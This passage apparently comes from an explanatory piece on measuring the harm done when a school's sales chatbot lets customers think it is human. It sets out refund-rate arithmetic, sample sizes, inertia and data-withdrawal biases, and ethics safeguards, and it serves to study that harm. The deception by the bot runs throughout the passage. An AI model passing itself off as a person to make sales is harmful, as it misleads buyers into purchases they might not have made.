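Customers who learned they had bought from a bot asked for refunds at a rate 7 percentage points higher than customers of the staff. Learning about the bot accounts for 5 of those points (12 − 7). The other 2 would come from differences in how the bot sold or whom it persuaded. If the survey shows that 60% of the bot's customers had thought it was a person, and the others learned nothing new, about 8% of the deceived customers (5 ÷ 0.6) asked for a refund because they learned it was a bot.

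By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a difference between 7% and 12% takes about 550 buyers in each group. If one chat in 20 ends in a purchase, each group needs about 11,000 chats, which is feasible for a large company but not for a small one.

A refund request shows that a customer who knows the truth would rather have the money than the course. This is close to the FTC's idea of injury, that people would have chosen differently without the deception, but a customer may also like the course and return it out of anger at the school. Asking customers for their reasons after the refund could help separate anger from not wanting the course. The refund should also end access to the course, because otherwise almost everyone would have a reason to ask for the money, whatever they thought of the bot.

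Many customers who regret the purchase won't ask for a refund. Some will not open the message or will put it off, and others will be embarrassed to admit, even with a click, that a program fooled them. The researchers can estimate the effect of inertia by giving another random group their money back after a week unless they click to keep the course. Suppose 65% click to keep it and 35% are refunded. The share who want their money back is then probably between the 12% who asked for a refund when they had to and the 35% who did nothing to stop one. Customers served by staff need the same test, since they put things off too.

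Letting customers withdraw their data creates another problem, because the angriest customers are the most likely to do it. If 60 of the 120 customers who asked for refunds also withdrew their data, the refund rate would fall to 60 out of 940, or 6.4%. That is below the 7% for customers who had not yet learned about the bot, so the effect would seem to disappear. The researchers should respect these requests but publish how many there were in each group.

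No published experiment appears to have combined all these steps, but most of them have precedents. The e-book experiment revealed the sponsorship and let people reverse their choice. Participants in the week-long study could delete their data after learning about the AI. The University of Virginia advises researchers who use deception to offer a second consent form after the debriefing. Outside research, Ashley Madison's class action settlement repaid customers for money spent on bots, but it came years after many of the purchases.

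The school's customers would still have been in an experiment they hadn't agreed to, so an independent review board should approve the design first. A refund also can't take back anything personal that a customer told the seller. The design is therefore suitable for short, impersonal sales chats but not for dating sites, where a customer may spend months attached to someone who does not exist.
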